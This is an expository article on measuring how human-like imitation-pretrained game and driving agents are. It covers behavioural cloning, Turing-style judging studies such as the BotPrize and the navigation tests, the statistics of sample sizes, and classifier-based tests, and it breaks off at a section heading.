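# Measuring how human-like imitation-pretrained game and driving agents behave

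## Imitation-pretrained agents and what "human-like" can mean

An imitation-pretrained agent is a program that plays a game or drives a vehicle and is first trained to predict what people did in recorded play or driving. One example is Pixels2Play-0.1, from the company Player2, which plays three-dimensional video games from the screen image. It learned from public videos and from paid players whose inputs the company recorded. *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes it as playing a wide range of games "with recognizable human-like behavior". One intended use is as an AI teammate in co-operative games when no friend is free. Such a teammate should behave like a person, and calling it "human-like" implies that it will. But "human-like" can mean several things, and imitation training does not guarantee all of them.

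### How an agent learns from recordings

An agent's policy is the part that learns. It is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a video game, the situation is what has appeared on the screen so far, and an action is a combination of keys, buttons and mouse movement.

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to give high probability to the action a person took next, given the recorded frames up to that moment. If o₁, …, oₜ are the frames up to time t and aₜ is the person's action, training minimises the sum of −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) over all recorded moments, where π is the policy. A moment adds about 0.7 to the sum if the policy gave the person's action a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The sum has no term for winning, surviving or reaching a destination. The method is old; ALVINN, a neural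 network from 1989, learned to steer a road vehicle this way. Its best-known weakness, also long recognised, appears in rollouts, which are runs where the agent's own actions affect what it meets next. Small errors can carry the policy into situations that the recordings barely cover.

Cloning needs recordings that include the actions, but most videos of people playing games show only the screen. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) addressed this problem for the building game Minecraft, and later work followed its approach. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, first had contractors play while software recorded both the screen and the inputs. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which action a player took between two consecutive frames. This task is easier than cloning because the network can also use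 later frames. For example, if an inventory window opens in the next frame, the player probably pressed the inventory key. The model correctly identified 90.6% of key presses and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement on recordings held back from training.

Baker and colleagues then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web and removed footage with face cameras, logos or the wrong game mode. The inverse dynamics model labelled the remaining 70,000 hours or so, and a policy with half a billion parameters learned from those labels by ordinary behavioural cloning. Faraz Torabi and colleagues had already combined an inverse dynamics model with behavioural cloning in 2018, but they used the cloned policy's own play as training data for the inverse dynamics model. VPT's inverse dynamics model learned only from human play and stayed fixed while the policy trained.

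Such labels are guesses, and *Pixels to Keys* (2026), an NVIDIA study of inverse dynamics models, warns that aggregate accuracy can mask failures on rare actions. If players press some key in one frame out of a thousand, a model that never predicts the key is still right in 99.9% of frames, and a policy cloned from its labels would learn never to press it.

NVIDIA's *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) extends cloning from one game to many, using 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games. Its action labels come from an overlay that some players broadcast, rather than from an inverse dynamics model. The overlay is a small picture of a game controller in the corner of the screen that lights up as the player presses buttons. One program finds the controller in the picture, and a neural network identifies the button presses and stick positions. In tests against true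 inputs, the button readings were right in 96% of frames.

NitroGen's training data leaves out much of the players' idleness, which matters a good deal for any claim that the agent is human-like. Magne and colleagues began with 71,000 hours of data and found that a model trained on all of it predicted "do nothing" too often, so they kept only stretches in which the player was pressing something at least half the time. That is sensible if the aim is an agent that gets things done, but people do stop and dawdle. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, count idle and pointless actions among the habits that make human players hard to imitate.

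Training does not always end with imitation. Baker and colleagues went on to train VPT by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to increase a reward. They rewarded the agent for obtaining the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe and penalized it for drifting away from the cloned policy. The penalty was meant to preserve the agent's skills, not to keep it human-like. The finished agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of ten-minute games, compared with 57% for human players with the same goal. It is still an imitation-pretrained agent, but its pretraining alone no longer determines how closely it resembles any human player.

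### Five claims

Competence is separate from human-likeness. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" systems, which do as well as people, from "human-like" ones, which show similar errors, uncertainty and spread of responses. A program can reach human level by methods no person would use, and a weaker one can still make very human mistakes. Even apart from competence, human-likeness is "not a single property to be maximized", according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For game and driving agents, it helps to separate five claims.

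- It looks human. Observers who watch the agent, or play against it, take it for a person. This is partly a claim about the observers, and what they notice.
- Its statistics match those of people. Speeds, positions, choices of weapon or gaps between cars have about the same distribution as in a reference population, the particular group of people with whom someone compares the agent.
- People can work with it. Someone who plays or drives alongside the agent can rely on the habits that serve with human partners.
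- It decides as people do. The process that leads from what is on the screen to the action resembles human perception and choice.
- It stays within human limits. The agent does not do things that no person would do in its place, and this holds in odd situations as well as everyday ones.

Evidence that an agent is human-like in one of these senses may count for little in another. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), cloned players of the co-operative card game Hanabi reproduced a risky kind of play but not the situations in which people choose it. A human partner trying to interpret these plays would notice the difference, though a simple count of them could miss it.

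The claim about decisions is the easiest to make without noticing. Ying and colleagues point out that a system might reach human-like judgements through internal representations that are not human-like. In a standard driving example, the car's brake light is on in nearly every frame where the driver is braking, so a policy can learn to brake because the light is on. Its predictions on the recordings look excellent. The Player2 team ran into a version of this problem. Players hold keys down for many frames, so the network could learn to copy the previous action and make little use of the picture. Yue and colleagues found that its scores on recorded play looked good while its actual play was poor, until they hid the earlier actions from it.

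### Boundedness and predictability

Boundedness is one of two properties that matter especially to people who hope imitation will produce safe agents. It means that an agent's actions stay within known limits, even in rare or new situations. An exact definition requires a range of situations and, for each situation s, a set L(s) of acceptable actions. The agent is bounded to level ε if the probability that it acts outside L(s) is at most ε for every s in the range. Bounding only the average probability across situations would be a much weaker condition, since an agent can have an excellent average and still do something terrible on rare occasions.

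Predictability is how accurately an observer can forecast what the agent will do. It depends on who the observer is, what they have seen of the agent, and how far ahead they must forecast. One way to measure it is to ask observers for probabilities and score those with the same −log penalty that cloning uses. By that measure, a perfect imitation may not be very predictable. If half of all players turn left at a fork and half turn right, an observer who knows nothing else can correctly predict the turn of a policy that matches them only half the time.

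An agent can be predictable or bounded without being both. A character that always walks off the same cliff is predictable, but it isn't bounded if cliffs are out of bounds. If a character instead wanders at random inside a fence, it is bounded, but its position a minute later can't be predicted.

Imitating people might make an agent easier to supervise. Reinforcement learning can settle on any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour no person would have thought of, and Yue and colleagues remark that the resulting game policies often differ markedly from human style. A cloned policy starts from things that people did. If that kept it within the range of human conduct even in situations with few recordings, a supervisor would know roughly the worst to expect. The policy might also be easier to predict. Ying and colleagues note that people work together by simulating one another's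 mental states and next actions, and they expect a system with human patterns of reasoning and behaviour to be easier to simulate in the same way. They give this as a reason for building such systems, but they don't measure it on a cloned game player.

People do reckless and spiteful things, especially in games, so behavior can be within human limits without being acceptable. In 2022, Baker and colleagues included "emulating inappropriate behavior" among the harms they thought might emerge as their method spread to other domains.

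### Which people?

Each of the five claims compares the agent with particular people, and whether the claim holds can depend on which people are chosen. Suppose novices at a game build one house an hour and experts build five. An agent that builds five is human-like compared with the experts but far outside the novices' range. An agent that builds three matches the average of a group that is half novices and half experts, though nobody in the group builds three.

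The numbers are made up, but real studies run into the same difficulty. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite an analysis of the shooter *Unreal Tournament 2004* in which less skilled players were statistical outliers when matched with experts. A test of human-likeness built on the experts' data might fail those players even though they were human. The opposite mistake is also possible. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that a highly skilled agent used in place of human players to test a game may never show a novice's confusion.

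Chess researchers define "human-like" by specifying which players they mean. Maia, a chess program described by Luo and colleagues, predicts the move a person would make, which is often not the best move. Its developers built a separate model for each band of player ratings, using twelve million online games per band. Researchers can then test whether a program plays like a person of a given strength, using games that were not in its training data.

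VPT's reference population is much harder to pin down. Its videos came from searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners", which may well turn up competent players giving lessons. After cloning, and before any further training, the model made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the contractors, whom Baker and colleagues call proficient, made 5.44. Much of this gap is probably a failure of imitation, but the model was imitating the players in the web videos, not the contractors, so some of it may reflect a difference between the two groups. The training results hint at such a difference. The model kept getting better at predicting the web videos, but after seven passes through the data it started to get worse at predicting the contractors. The contractors may play differently, or their footage may just look different, and Baker and colleagues leave both explanations open.

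NitroGen learned from the videos of 818 people who display their controllers. This practice began among speedrunners (players who race to finish a game) and later spread to more casual players. The newer version of Pixels2Play learned from experienced players, who were told to record only active play. Neither group is representative of people who play games, or of people in general.

### What the recent agents report

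The evidence for human-like behaviour in the 2025 Pixels2Play-0.1 paper is little more than videos of the agent playing. Yue and colleagues say their evaluation is mainly qualitative. They judge the agent's skill to be that of a human novice. It can play most of the games it trained on, but a skilled person will beat it.

Its successor, *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026), uses more tests and more data, with over 8,300 hours of recorded play. It states that its best model is "competitive with human players". The researchers timed laps in a hovercraft game and counted hits in a simple shooter. They also had people watch 20 videos from each model, without knowing which model had made them, and count six kinds of fault: behaviour that does not look human (such as running in loops or moving backwards), hitting walls, shooting into the air, missing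 targets, standing idle and shaking the camera.

This is the closest thing to a test of human-likeness for any of these agents, but it mostly measures skill. Human players also hit walls, miss and stand idle, so an agent with a very low count might be less like a person than one with a middling count. The main results compare models of four sizes only with one another, so they show that viewers preferred the larger models but not how a video of a person would have scored. The paper also remarks that the network held keys down for several frames before switching, as people do, when it had access to its own earlier actions, which were hidden in the 2025 version. This bears more directly on human-likeness, but the evidence is again a set of videos.

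Magne and colleagues tested NitroGen on 30 tasks in 10 games, including boss fights and finding the way to a given place, with five attempts at each task. Human evaluators decided whether the agent had completed the task. The headline result also measures completion. After both models had trained on a game new to NitroGen, it improved on a model trained from scratch by up to 52%. The paper refers to real players only when describing the training data, and it does not test whether NitroGen moves, hesitates or errs as they do.

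Even the task results depend on the setting. Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, ran the released NitroGen and the smallest of the newer Pixels2Play models on the first level of the 1996 shooter *Quake*, giving each five two-minute runs. Neither got far. This is weak evidence of what either agent can do at its best, because five runs are very few and NitroGen played through a home-made gamepad-to-keyboard converter with no jump button. Malyshau's own small cloned agent got further but did not finish the level in any of 40 runs. When he trained that agent for longer or showed it its past actions, it predicted recorded human play better but did not consistently play better.

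Agents can also play well without acting like people. In *Stack more levels* (2026), agents that had learned Super Mario from rewards played it well but almost never chose the action that a person had chosen. A completion rate like NitroGen's therefore can't replace a comparison with people.

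## Tests in which people judge whether a player is human

In a Turing-style test, judges watch or encounter a player and try to tell whether a person or a program is in control. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a judge should question a person and a machine by text and work out which is which. Judges of game players can rarely ask questions, so they rely on how the player moves, aims and reacts.

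The designer of such a test must decide whether judges will play or watch. Judges who watch a video can pause and replay it, but they see only what was recorded. Playing lets judges block the agent's path, ambush it, or stand still and see what it does, but it also takes up attention. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which some players concentrated on winning and others on judging, which made the verdicts unreliable.

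Results depend on whether judges see players one at a time or in pairs. If each pair contains one person and one agent, a judge who can't tell them apart will be right half the time, however suspicious that judge is. Judging single players has no such baseline, because a judge who thinks the game is full of bots will call most of the people bots too. Researchers can also have judges rank several agents, but then an agent's score depends on which others are included. The choice of judges and clips can change the result a good deal.

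### Judges who play

The best-known test of this kind is the BotPrize, a competition that began in 2008 and used the shooter *Unreal Tournament 2004*. Roughly equal numbers of bots and people fought one another. Along with ordinary weapons, each player carried a judging gun for tagging opponents as human or bot. A bot's humanness rating was the percentage of tags it received that marked it as human, and the grand prize required a rating above 50%.

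Nobody won the grand prize until 2012, when two bots passed the mark. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen report in *BotPrize 2012 Champion* that MirrorBot scored 52.2% and their own bot, UT^2, scored 51.9%, while the other four bots scored 36.0%, 26.1%, 21.7% and 16.0%. The human players averaged only 40%, according to UT Austin News, in *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary*.

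These ratings rest on very few judgements. The percentages correspond to 12 "human" tags out of 23 for MirrorBot and 14 out of 27 for UT^2, so one tag fewer would have left either bot below 50%. The 95% interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the data) runs from about 33% to 71% for MirrorBot and from 34% to 69% for UT^2. Miikkulainen told UT Austin News that the result was "not a fluke". UT^2's win in a warm-up contest the month before gives that claim some support, but the final scores alone can't show whether he was right.

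Oddly, the people scored lower than the winning bots. Gizmodo fairly objected that human players should have scored 100%, and concluded that the judges had failed to recognise them. The judges also seem to have been suspicious of everyone, since about half the players were people and the judges still called people bots 60% of the time. This makes the 50% threshold a poor test, because a bot that played exactly like the average human contestant would have scored about 40% and failed.

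A better standard is the score of the people in the same matches, who averaged 40%. By that standard, the third-placed bot, at 36%, was close to human, and the winners scored higher than the people did. The six bots averaged 34%, so the judges did only slightly better than random guessing.

A bot can be judged human more often than actual people are if it shows more of the behavior judges look for. Its designers spend months on that behavior, while a human contestant may just be trying to win the match.

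Neither winner was an imitation-pretrained agent, though both used human behaviour. MirrorBot, written by Mihai Polceanu, used ordinary routines to move around and collect weapons, but it could also copy another player's movements in real time. If that player was a person, copying made the bot's movements more human-like. Polceanu argues in *MirrorBot* that the mirroring helped the bot's score. The method suits a test in which the judges also play, because they may see the bot repeat their own habits.

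UT^2 was made of modules ranked by priority. Its fighting behavior came from neuroevolution, which breeds neural networks over many generations and keeps the best performers, in this case those that dealt damage, avoided damage and didn't hit walls. Evolution would have produced perfect aim without limits, so Schrum and colleagues made the bot less accurate when it moved fast or shot from far away. When the bot explored a level or got stuck, it replayed a recorded path that a person had taken near the same spot, and if the path ran out it picked another. The bot also pretended to take part in the judging. Schrum told UT Austin News that people chase particular enemies even when it does them no good, and that the team could mimic this behavior.

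The BotPrize therefore tells us little about behavioural cloning, though it tells us a good deal about judges.

Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, also had people play against the agents they were judging, but without a judging gun or human opponents for comparison. Fifteen people played in teams of two, in a game where each team tries to hold a marked zone for a total of eight seconds. They faced three kinds of opponent, none of which had learned from recorded human play. The first followed hand-written rules, and the second was a single policy trained by reinforcement learning. The third used a language model that received a short description of the game about twice a second and assigned each agent one of four skills: heading for the zone, fighting, defending the zone or retreating for health. A separate policy, trained by reinforcement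 learning, carried out each skill.

At the end, the players said which team felt most like competent human players. Nine chose the language-model team, five the single policy and one the rule-based team. Hösch and colleagues report p = 0.027 for a chi-square test against an even split, though the standard calculation on those counts gives about 0.04. The preference is probably real with either value, but the players were comparing only three bot teams. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, where 3 is neutral, the language-model team averaged 2.8 and the others scored lower. Hösch and colleagues suspect that people give opponents lower scores when they know they are facing AI. The study had no human team, so we can't tell what a person would have scored, and the BotPrize results give us reason not to assume it would have been a 5.

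The word "competent" also makes the verdict partly about skill. The language-model team won 25.6% of its games against the participants, the rule-based team 13.3% and the single policy 1.1%. Five people still picked the single policy, so skill can't be the whole explanation.

The players' comments often contradict each other. Some thought that going for a health pickup when badly hurt was human. Others noticed that the rule-based agents always did so at the same level of health, and took that as a sign of a bot. One player thought jumping while shooting from behind a wall was quite human. Another thought the erratic jumping showed that the agents were bots, but added that they might just be terrible human gamers.

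### Judges who watch pairs of clips

Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues at Microsoft designed a more controlled test in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021). They reduced a commercial combat game to one activity, running across a large map to a target. In their Human Navigation Turing Test, judges watched two clips side by side and answered the question "Which video is more likely to be human?"

Seven people who knew the map made the human recordings, and the test used recordings from three of them. The agents had learned to reach the target through reinforcement learning. The "symbolic" agent received only numbers such as its position and the direction of the target, while the "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image of the scene. Sixty Microsoft employees judged the recordings, 30 for each agent. Each judge saw ten pairs of recordings. Six pairs matched a person with one of the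 agents, and four matched the agents with each other.

Judges correctly identified the person 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% of the time against the symbolic one. Both agents reliably reached their targets, so the judges must have been reacting to something other than failure to reach them.

The symbolic agent fooled judges slightly more often when it appeared next to a person, but when judges compared the two agents directly, most chose the hybrid as more human-like. Judges who had been comparing people with the hybrid agent chose the hybrid 78% of the time, while those who had been comparing people with the symbolic agent chose the hybrid 62% of the time. Devlin and colleagues had matched the clips in the two groups, so they suspect that what judges have already seen shifts their idea of what looks human. They also trained classifiers to judge automatically, since human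 judges are slow and expensive.

Two years later, Milani and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2021 study, built an agent to pass the test. They watched the older agents and identified three behaviours that didn't look human: swinging the camera about, running into walls, and sometimes moving more slowly than expected. They started from the hybrid agent's design, penalised each behaviour during training, and let the agent turn by finer angles. The new agent still learned by reinforcement learning, without human recordings.

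This time the judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Fifty judged each of the older agents and 92 judged the new one. Everyone judging a given agent saw the same six pairs of clips, each with one clip of a person and one of that agent. The researchers chose the agent clips at random from 100 recorded runs per agent, after leaving out very short ones.

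Milani and colleagues defined a pass exactly, which Devlin and colleagues had not done. They calculated each judge's proportion of correct answers and took the median across judges. They then resampled the judges 10,000 times to estimate how much the median might vary by chance. An agent passed if the resulting 95% interval included 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Both older agents failed with a median of 0.83; the intervals were 0.67 to 1.00 for the symbolic agent and 0.83 to 1.00 for the hybrid. The new agent passed with a median of 0.50 and an interval of 0.50 to 0.50.

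The interval has no width because each judge saw so few pairs, not because the estimate is precise. A judge who sees six pairs can only score 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on, and the median stays at one of those values until enough judges move to the next. If every judge had a 57% chance of being right on each pair, the median judge would still get three out of six, and the agent would pass no matter how many judges took part. The criterion therefore can't detect an ability to spot the agent that is up to about seven points above chance. The new agent was clearly much harder to spot than the old ones, but the result doesn't show that judges were only guessing.

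#### What the judges looked for

Milani and colleagues also asked the judges to explain their choices, and sorted 395 of the explanations by the features they mentioned. The most common feature was how smoothly the character or camera moved, which made up about 40% of the reasons for calling a clip human-like and 49% of the reasons for calling one unlike a human. Judges also often mentioned whether the character seemed to have a goal, and whether it responded to its surroundings, for instance by keeping to a path or picking up useful items. Some mentioned collisions, and others cited only a feeling.

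Judges who were usually right relied on much the same features as those who were usually wrong, but interpreted them differently. The accurate judges tended to associate smooth movement with people, while the inaccurate ones more often took very smooth movement as a sign of AI, apparently because they expected a machine to navigate better than a person. That expectation was wrong for these agents but could be right for later ones. Milani and colleagues note that identifying the AI as the jerkier player only works if nobody has designed it to move less jerkily than a person.

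The new agent's designers had removed some of the faults that judges use to identify a bot, so its pass on the test is good evidence that those faults were gone or rare. The pass is much weaker evidence that the agent chooses routes, hesitates or gets lost as people do, because most judges weren't checking for that.

The judges' familiarity with this game and with action games in general explained between 1% and 6% of the variation in their accuracy, which is consistent with no effect. Milani and colleagues think this is because everybody knows what walking and running look like, but expect experience to matter in the full game. If they are right, novices may be adequate judges of whether a character moves like a human, but poor judges of whether its tactics are those of a human expert.

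The judges' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They were about as confident when judging the new agent, where half their answers were wrong, as when judging the symbolic agent, which they usually recognized as artificial.

Judges may also interpret the question differently from how the researchers intended. The 2023 judges had to say which video "navigates more like a human would in the real world". The researchers wanted believable movement, not movement that looks as if someone is holding a controller. But of the 53 explanations they checked, 11 were clearly about how people play video games, only two were clearly about real life, and the other 40 could have meant either. The difference matters because players do many things that pedestrians don't. For example, one judge marked a clip down because the jump would have badly hurt a real person.

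### Simulated hands and selected clips

Apart from a user study of a cloned *Counter-Strike* player, few studies have asked people to judge behavioural cloning in games. Two recent studies include a cloned agent, but it controls a simulated hand that opens a door, hammers a nail, turns a pen in its fingers or moves a ball. Their findings about cloning may not apply to games or driving.

Both studies were mainly about another method, which uses macro actions, short sequences of actions that the agent carries out as a block. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 25 recordings of people per task and trained on 22 of them. They cut these into sequences of eight or nine consecutive hand commands, which a neural network compressed into a codebook of 8 or 16 entries, each standing for a type of movement.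 Reinforcement learning then trained a policy to choose the next entry, and the network turned that entry into commands suited to the hand's current position.

Nineteen judges took two tests. In the direct test they saw a human clip next to an agent's clip and picked the human one. In the ranking test they saw pairs drawn from the people and agents, often two agents, and picked whichever looked more human-like. A player's ranking score was the share of its pairs in which judges picked it.

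In *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) repeated both tests with 22 judges. Their own agents used a two-level codebook to capture finer differences between movements. The table gives the main results for RLPD, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that gave the highest scores with macro actions.

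| | Fooled judges in direct test, 2025 | Ranking score, 2025 | Fooled judges in direct test, 2026 | Ranking score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human clips | – | 74% | – | 71% |
| Two-level macro actions | – | – | 43% | 54% |
| Macro actions | 39% | 71% | 37% | 48% |
| Behavioural cloning | 24% | 43% | 24% | – |
| Same algorithm without macro actions | 24% | 38% | 25% | – |

In the 2025 ranking, the best agent won 71% of its pairings and the human clips won 74%, which Guo and colleagues call comparable. But when judges saw the same agent directly beside a person, they picked the person 61% of the time. The ranking makes the gap look smaller because the person and the agent both won easily against weak agents, one of which won only 14% of its pairings. The 2026 ranking left the weak agents out, and the older macro-action method dropped from 71% to 48%. It still fooled judges about as often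 in the direct test, so the drop mostly reflects stronger opponents rather than less human movement.

Plain cloning did badly in the direct test, where it fooled judges 24% of the time. This low rate may reflect the agent's lack of skill more than its style of movement, since judges could identify it by its failures even if its fingers moved quite naturally. The cloned agent completed only 11% of its attempts on average, and none with the hammer, whereas every human recording showed a success. Judges who explained their low rankings made remarks such as "It fails the task" and "Can't even lift the hammer." The agent also had very little to learn from, with only 22 recordings per task. These studies don't show whether the game-playing agents trained on thousands of hours of video would do better or worse with judges.

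Judges noticed how the agents moved as well as how skilled they were. The reinforcement-learning agent without macro actions opened the door in 96% of its attempts, but it pressed the handle with the back of its hand, and one judge complained that it had "opened the door rudely".

The human clips were also an imperfect standard, because people had made them by controlling the simulated hand remotely, which adds some jerkiness. Luqman and colleagues mention a judge who mistook a real person for a machine because the hand overshot the target and corrected itself twice. In the 2025 pen task, only two judges ranked the human clip first, while six chose one of the macro-action agents and five chose the agent trained without macro actions.

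#### Choosing the best runs

A further complication in the 2026 study is how Luqman and colleagues chose the clips. For each agent and task, they recorded 25 runs, ranked them by a score that combined success with human-likeness, and picked each clip at random from the top five. They did this for every agent so that none had an unfair advantage.

Showing judges only the best fifth of an agent's behaviour is reasonable for a comparison between agents, but it changes what a direct comparison with people can show. An agent might move just like a person in five runs out of 25 and flail in the other 20. Judges who saw only the top five could do no better than guess, so the agent would pass, even though somebody who worked alongside it would see it flail four times out of five.

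The real agents may not be that uneven, but the ball-moving task shows how large the effect could be. The best agent succeeded there in 23% of its attempts, or about six runs in 25. The top five runs could all have been successes, in which case no judge saw the agent fail, even though it failed in most of its runs. The selection score also included human-likeness, so the researchers had partly filtered the clips for the quality the judges would assess.

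A test on the best runs shows what an agent can do when things go well, and even then the best agent fooled judges less than half the time. A random sample, like the one in the Microsoft studies, would measure typical behaviour. For judging safety, the five worst runs would be more informative than either.

### How many verdicts are enough

With n independent verdicts and a true rate p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). In the direct test of the 2026 study, the 22 judges each saw 24 pairs, for a total of 528 verdicts. If all 528 verdicts had been independent and about one agent, the margin at a rate of 50% would be about ±4 percentage points.

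But they were spread over ten agents, so each agent received only about 53. The best agent's 43% therefore has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 56%. That range includes 50%, which could count as passing, but it also includes rates at which judges spot the agent more than two times out of three. The six-point improvement over the older macro-action agent has a margin of error of about 19 points. Luqman and colleagues acknowledge that a larger group of judges and formal significance tests would strengthen their findings.

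Small differences need a lot of verdicts. Suppose judges really can tell an agent from a person, but only just, so that they are right 55% of the time. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting such an effect (this is called 80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of verdicts they need is

n ≈ [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780.

None of these studies collected that many verdicts on a single agent. The new navigation agent in the 2023 study came closest, with 552 verdicts from 92 judges. The agents in the 2021 study received 180 verdicts each, and those in the 2025 hand study received about 76 each.

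Defining a pass as "we found no significant difference" is a problem because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. If a judge sees 20 pairs and gets ten right, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's accuracy runs from about 30% to 70%. The agent passes, but so would many agents that judges can usually identify. Worse, a researcher can make an agent more likely to pass by recruiting fewer judges.

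In an equivalence test, the agent passes only if the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. The researcher sets that margin in advance, say five points either side of 50%. In the usual version of the test, the whole 90% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy must then lie between 45% and 55%. Even if the judges were guessing, the study would need about 860 independent verdicts to give the agent an 80% chance of passing. With a small sample the agent fails, as it should. The five-point margin is a judgement about what matters, and someone testing a computer opponent for a casual game might well accept ten.

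All these figures depend on the verdicts being independent, which they aren't if the same person gives many of them. A judge who has decided that bots move smoothly will apply that idea to every pair. The usual correction divides the number of verdicts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of verdicts per judge and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts from the same judge. With 24 verdicts per judge and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.3. The 528 verdicts would count as about 160 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 4 points to nearly 8. If each judge gave the same answer every time, the 528 verdicts would count as 22, one per judge.

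The 0.1 is only an illustration, and the real correlation may be lower. In the 2021 navigation study, the judges' individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 in both groups. If the verdicts had been independent, it would have been about 0.15 in one group and 0.17 in the other, so there is little sign that some judges were consistently better than others.

Repeated clips are harder to correct for. Every judge of a given navigation agent saw the same six pairs, and one of those clips may have contained an unusually clumsy or graceful turn. Adding judges would make the estimate for those six pairs more precise but would provide no new information about the agent's other runs. Recording more runs and showing different ones to each judge would be a better use of the same effort.

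## Classifiers and bot detectors as judges of human-likeness

Researchers can use a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to judge thousands of recordings far more cheaply than people can. They label each recording "human" or "agent", train the classifier on some of them, and count how often it labels the rest correctly. Statisticians call this a classifier two-sample test. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016).

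### What a classifier's accuracy proves

Suppose half of the test recordings come from people and half from the agent. For any set A of possible recordings, let P(A) be the probability that a human recording falls in A, and Q(A) the probability that one of the agent's does. If A is the set that the classifier labels "human", the classifier is right about people with probability P(A) and right about the agent with probability 1 − Q(A). Its overall accuracy is

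½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A)).

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. The best possible classifier uses the set A for which P(A) − Q(A) is largest, so its accuracy is ½ + ½TV. *Extreme classification* (Bleakley and Ramdas, 2026) sets out this derivation. At a distance of 0, the best classifier can only guess, and at a distance of 1, it never makes a mistake.

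No classifier can be more accurate than the best possible one, so any classifier's accuracy gives a minimum for the distance: TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 60% means the distance is at least 0.2, so some kind of recording is at least 20 percentage points more common from one source than from the other. For example, if people jump in 50% of their recordings and the agent jumps in 30%, a classifier that labels recordings with a jump "human" and the rest "agent" will be right 60% of the time.

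The accuracy in this formula is the long-run rate, which a small test set estimates imprecisely. If a classifier gets 60 out of 100 recordings right, the lower 95% limit on its true accuracy is about 52%, which gives a minimum distance of only 0.04. If it gets 6,000 out of 10,000 right, the minimum distance rises to 0.18. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, recommend reporting a minimum distance of this kind because two distributions are seldom exactly the same. With enough recordings, almost any agent would fail a test of whether it behaves identically to people, so the size of the difference is more informative.

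#### Why chance accuracy proves little

A classifier score of 50% shows only that the distance between human and agent behavior is at least zero, which is true of any agent. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, note that each classifier gives its own lower bound. Low bounds from many good classifiers suggest that the distance is small, but one low bound may just mean that the classifier is bad.

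Bleakley and Ramdas give an example with numbers instead of recordings. One source produces 2, 5 or 7, the other produces 0, 4 or 7, and both produce 7 about 60% of the time, so the distance between them is 0.4. Someone who knew this could identify the source of every number except 7 and, by guessing on the 7s, would be right 70% of the time overall. But a classifier that sees one example from each source, and assigns a new number to the source whose example is closer, is right only 49.2% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

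Świechowski and Ślęzak trained neural networks to tell people from bots in *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*, a turn-based combat game. The bots had not learned from people; they used hand-written scoring rules and a search through possible moves. The networks were rated by F1 score, which combines the share of players in each category that a classifier finds with the share of its labels that are right. A perfect score is 1. A network given only maps of the battlefield scored 0.59. On the same matches, a network given running totals, such as damage dealt and grenades used, scored 0.88, and one given both kinds of input scored 0.92. A developer who had tried only the map network might have thought the bots played much like people.

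These scores don't convert directly into a distance, because 96% of the matches were between two bots. A classifier that always answered "bot" would have been right nearly every time. Averaging the accuracy on people and the accuracy on bots corrects for this imbalance. The combined network identified 81% of the human players, and its other scores imply that it identified over 99% of the bots. The average is about 90%, so the distance was at least about 0.8.

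A classifier can also do badly because the recordings contain too little evidence to tell agents from humans. Świechowski and Ślęzak give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where choosing at random is a sensible way to play, so little distinguishes a bot from a person. Rare behaviour is hard to detect for a related reason, because something that only the agent does, in one recording out of 200, adds at most a quarter of a percentage point to the best possible accuracy.

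#### Differences that don't matter

A classifier can reach high accuracy by using differences that have nothing to do with behaviour. In the navigation study by Devlin and colleagues, the human players had to stop each recording by hand, so their characters stood still for a moment at the end. The researchers cut the last one to three seconds from the human clips, because a classifier could otherwise have scored very well just by detecting the pause.

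The two sets of recordings also need to cover similar situations. If an agent drove mostly at night and the people drove mostly by day, a classifier could tell them apart by the headlights. In road tests of self-driving cars, the same software can appear better or worse just because the traffic was different, and Lu and colleagues use the classifier test to find such differences between sets of drives.

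### The automated Navigation Turing Test

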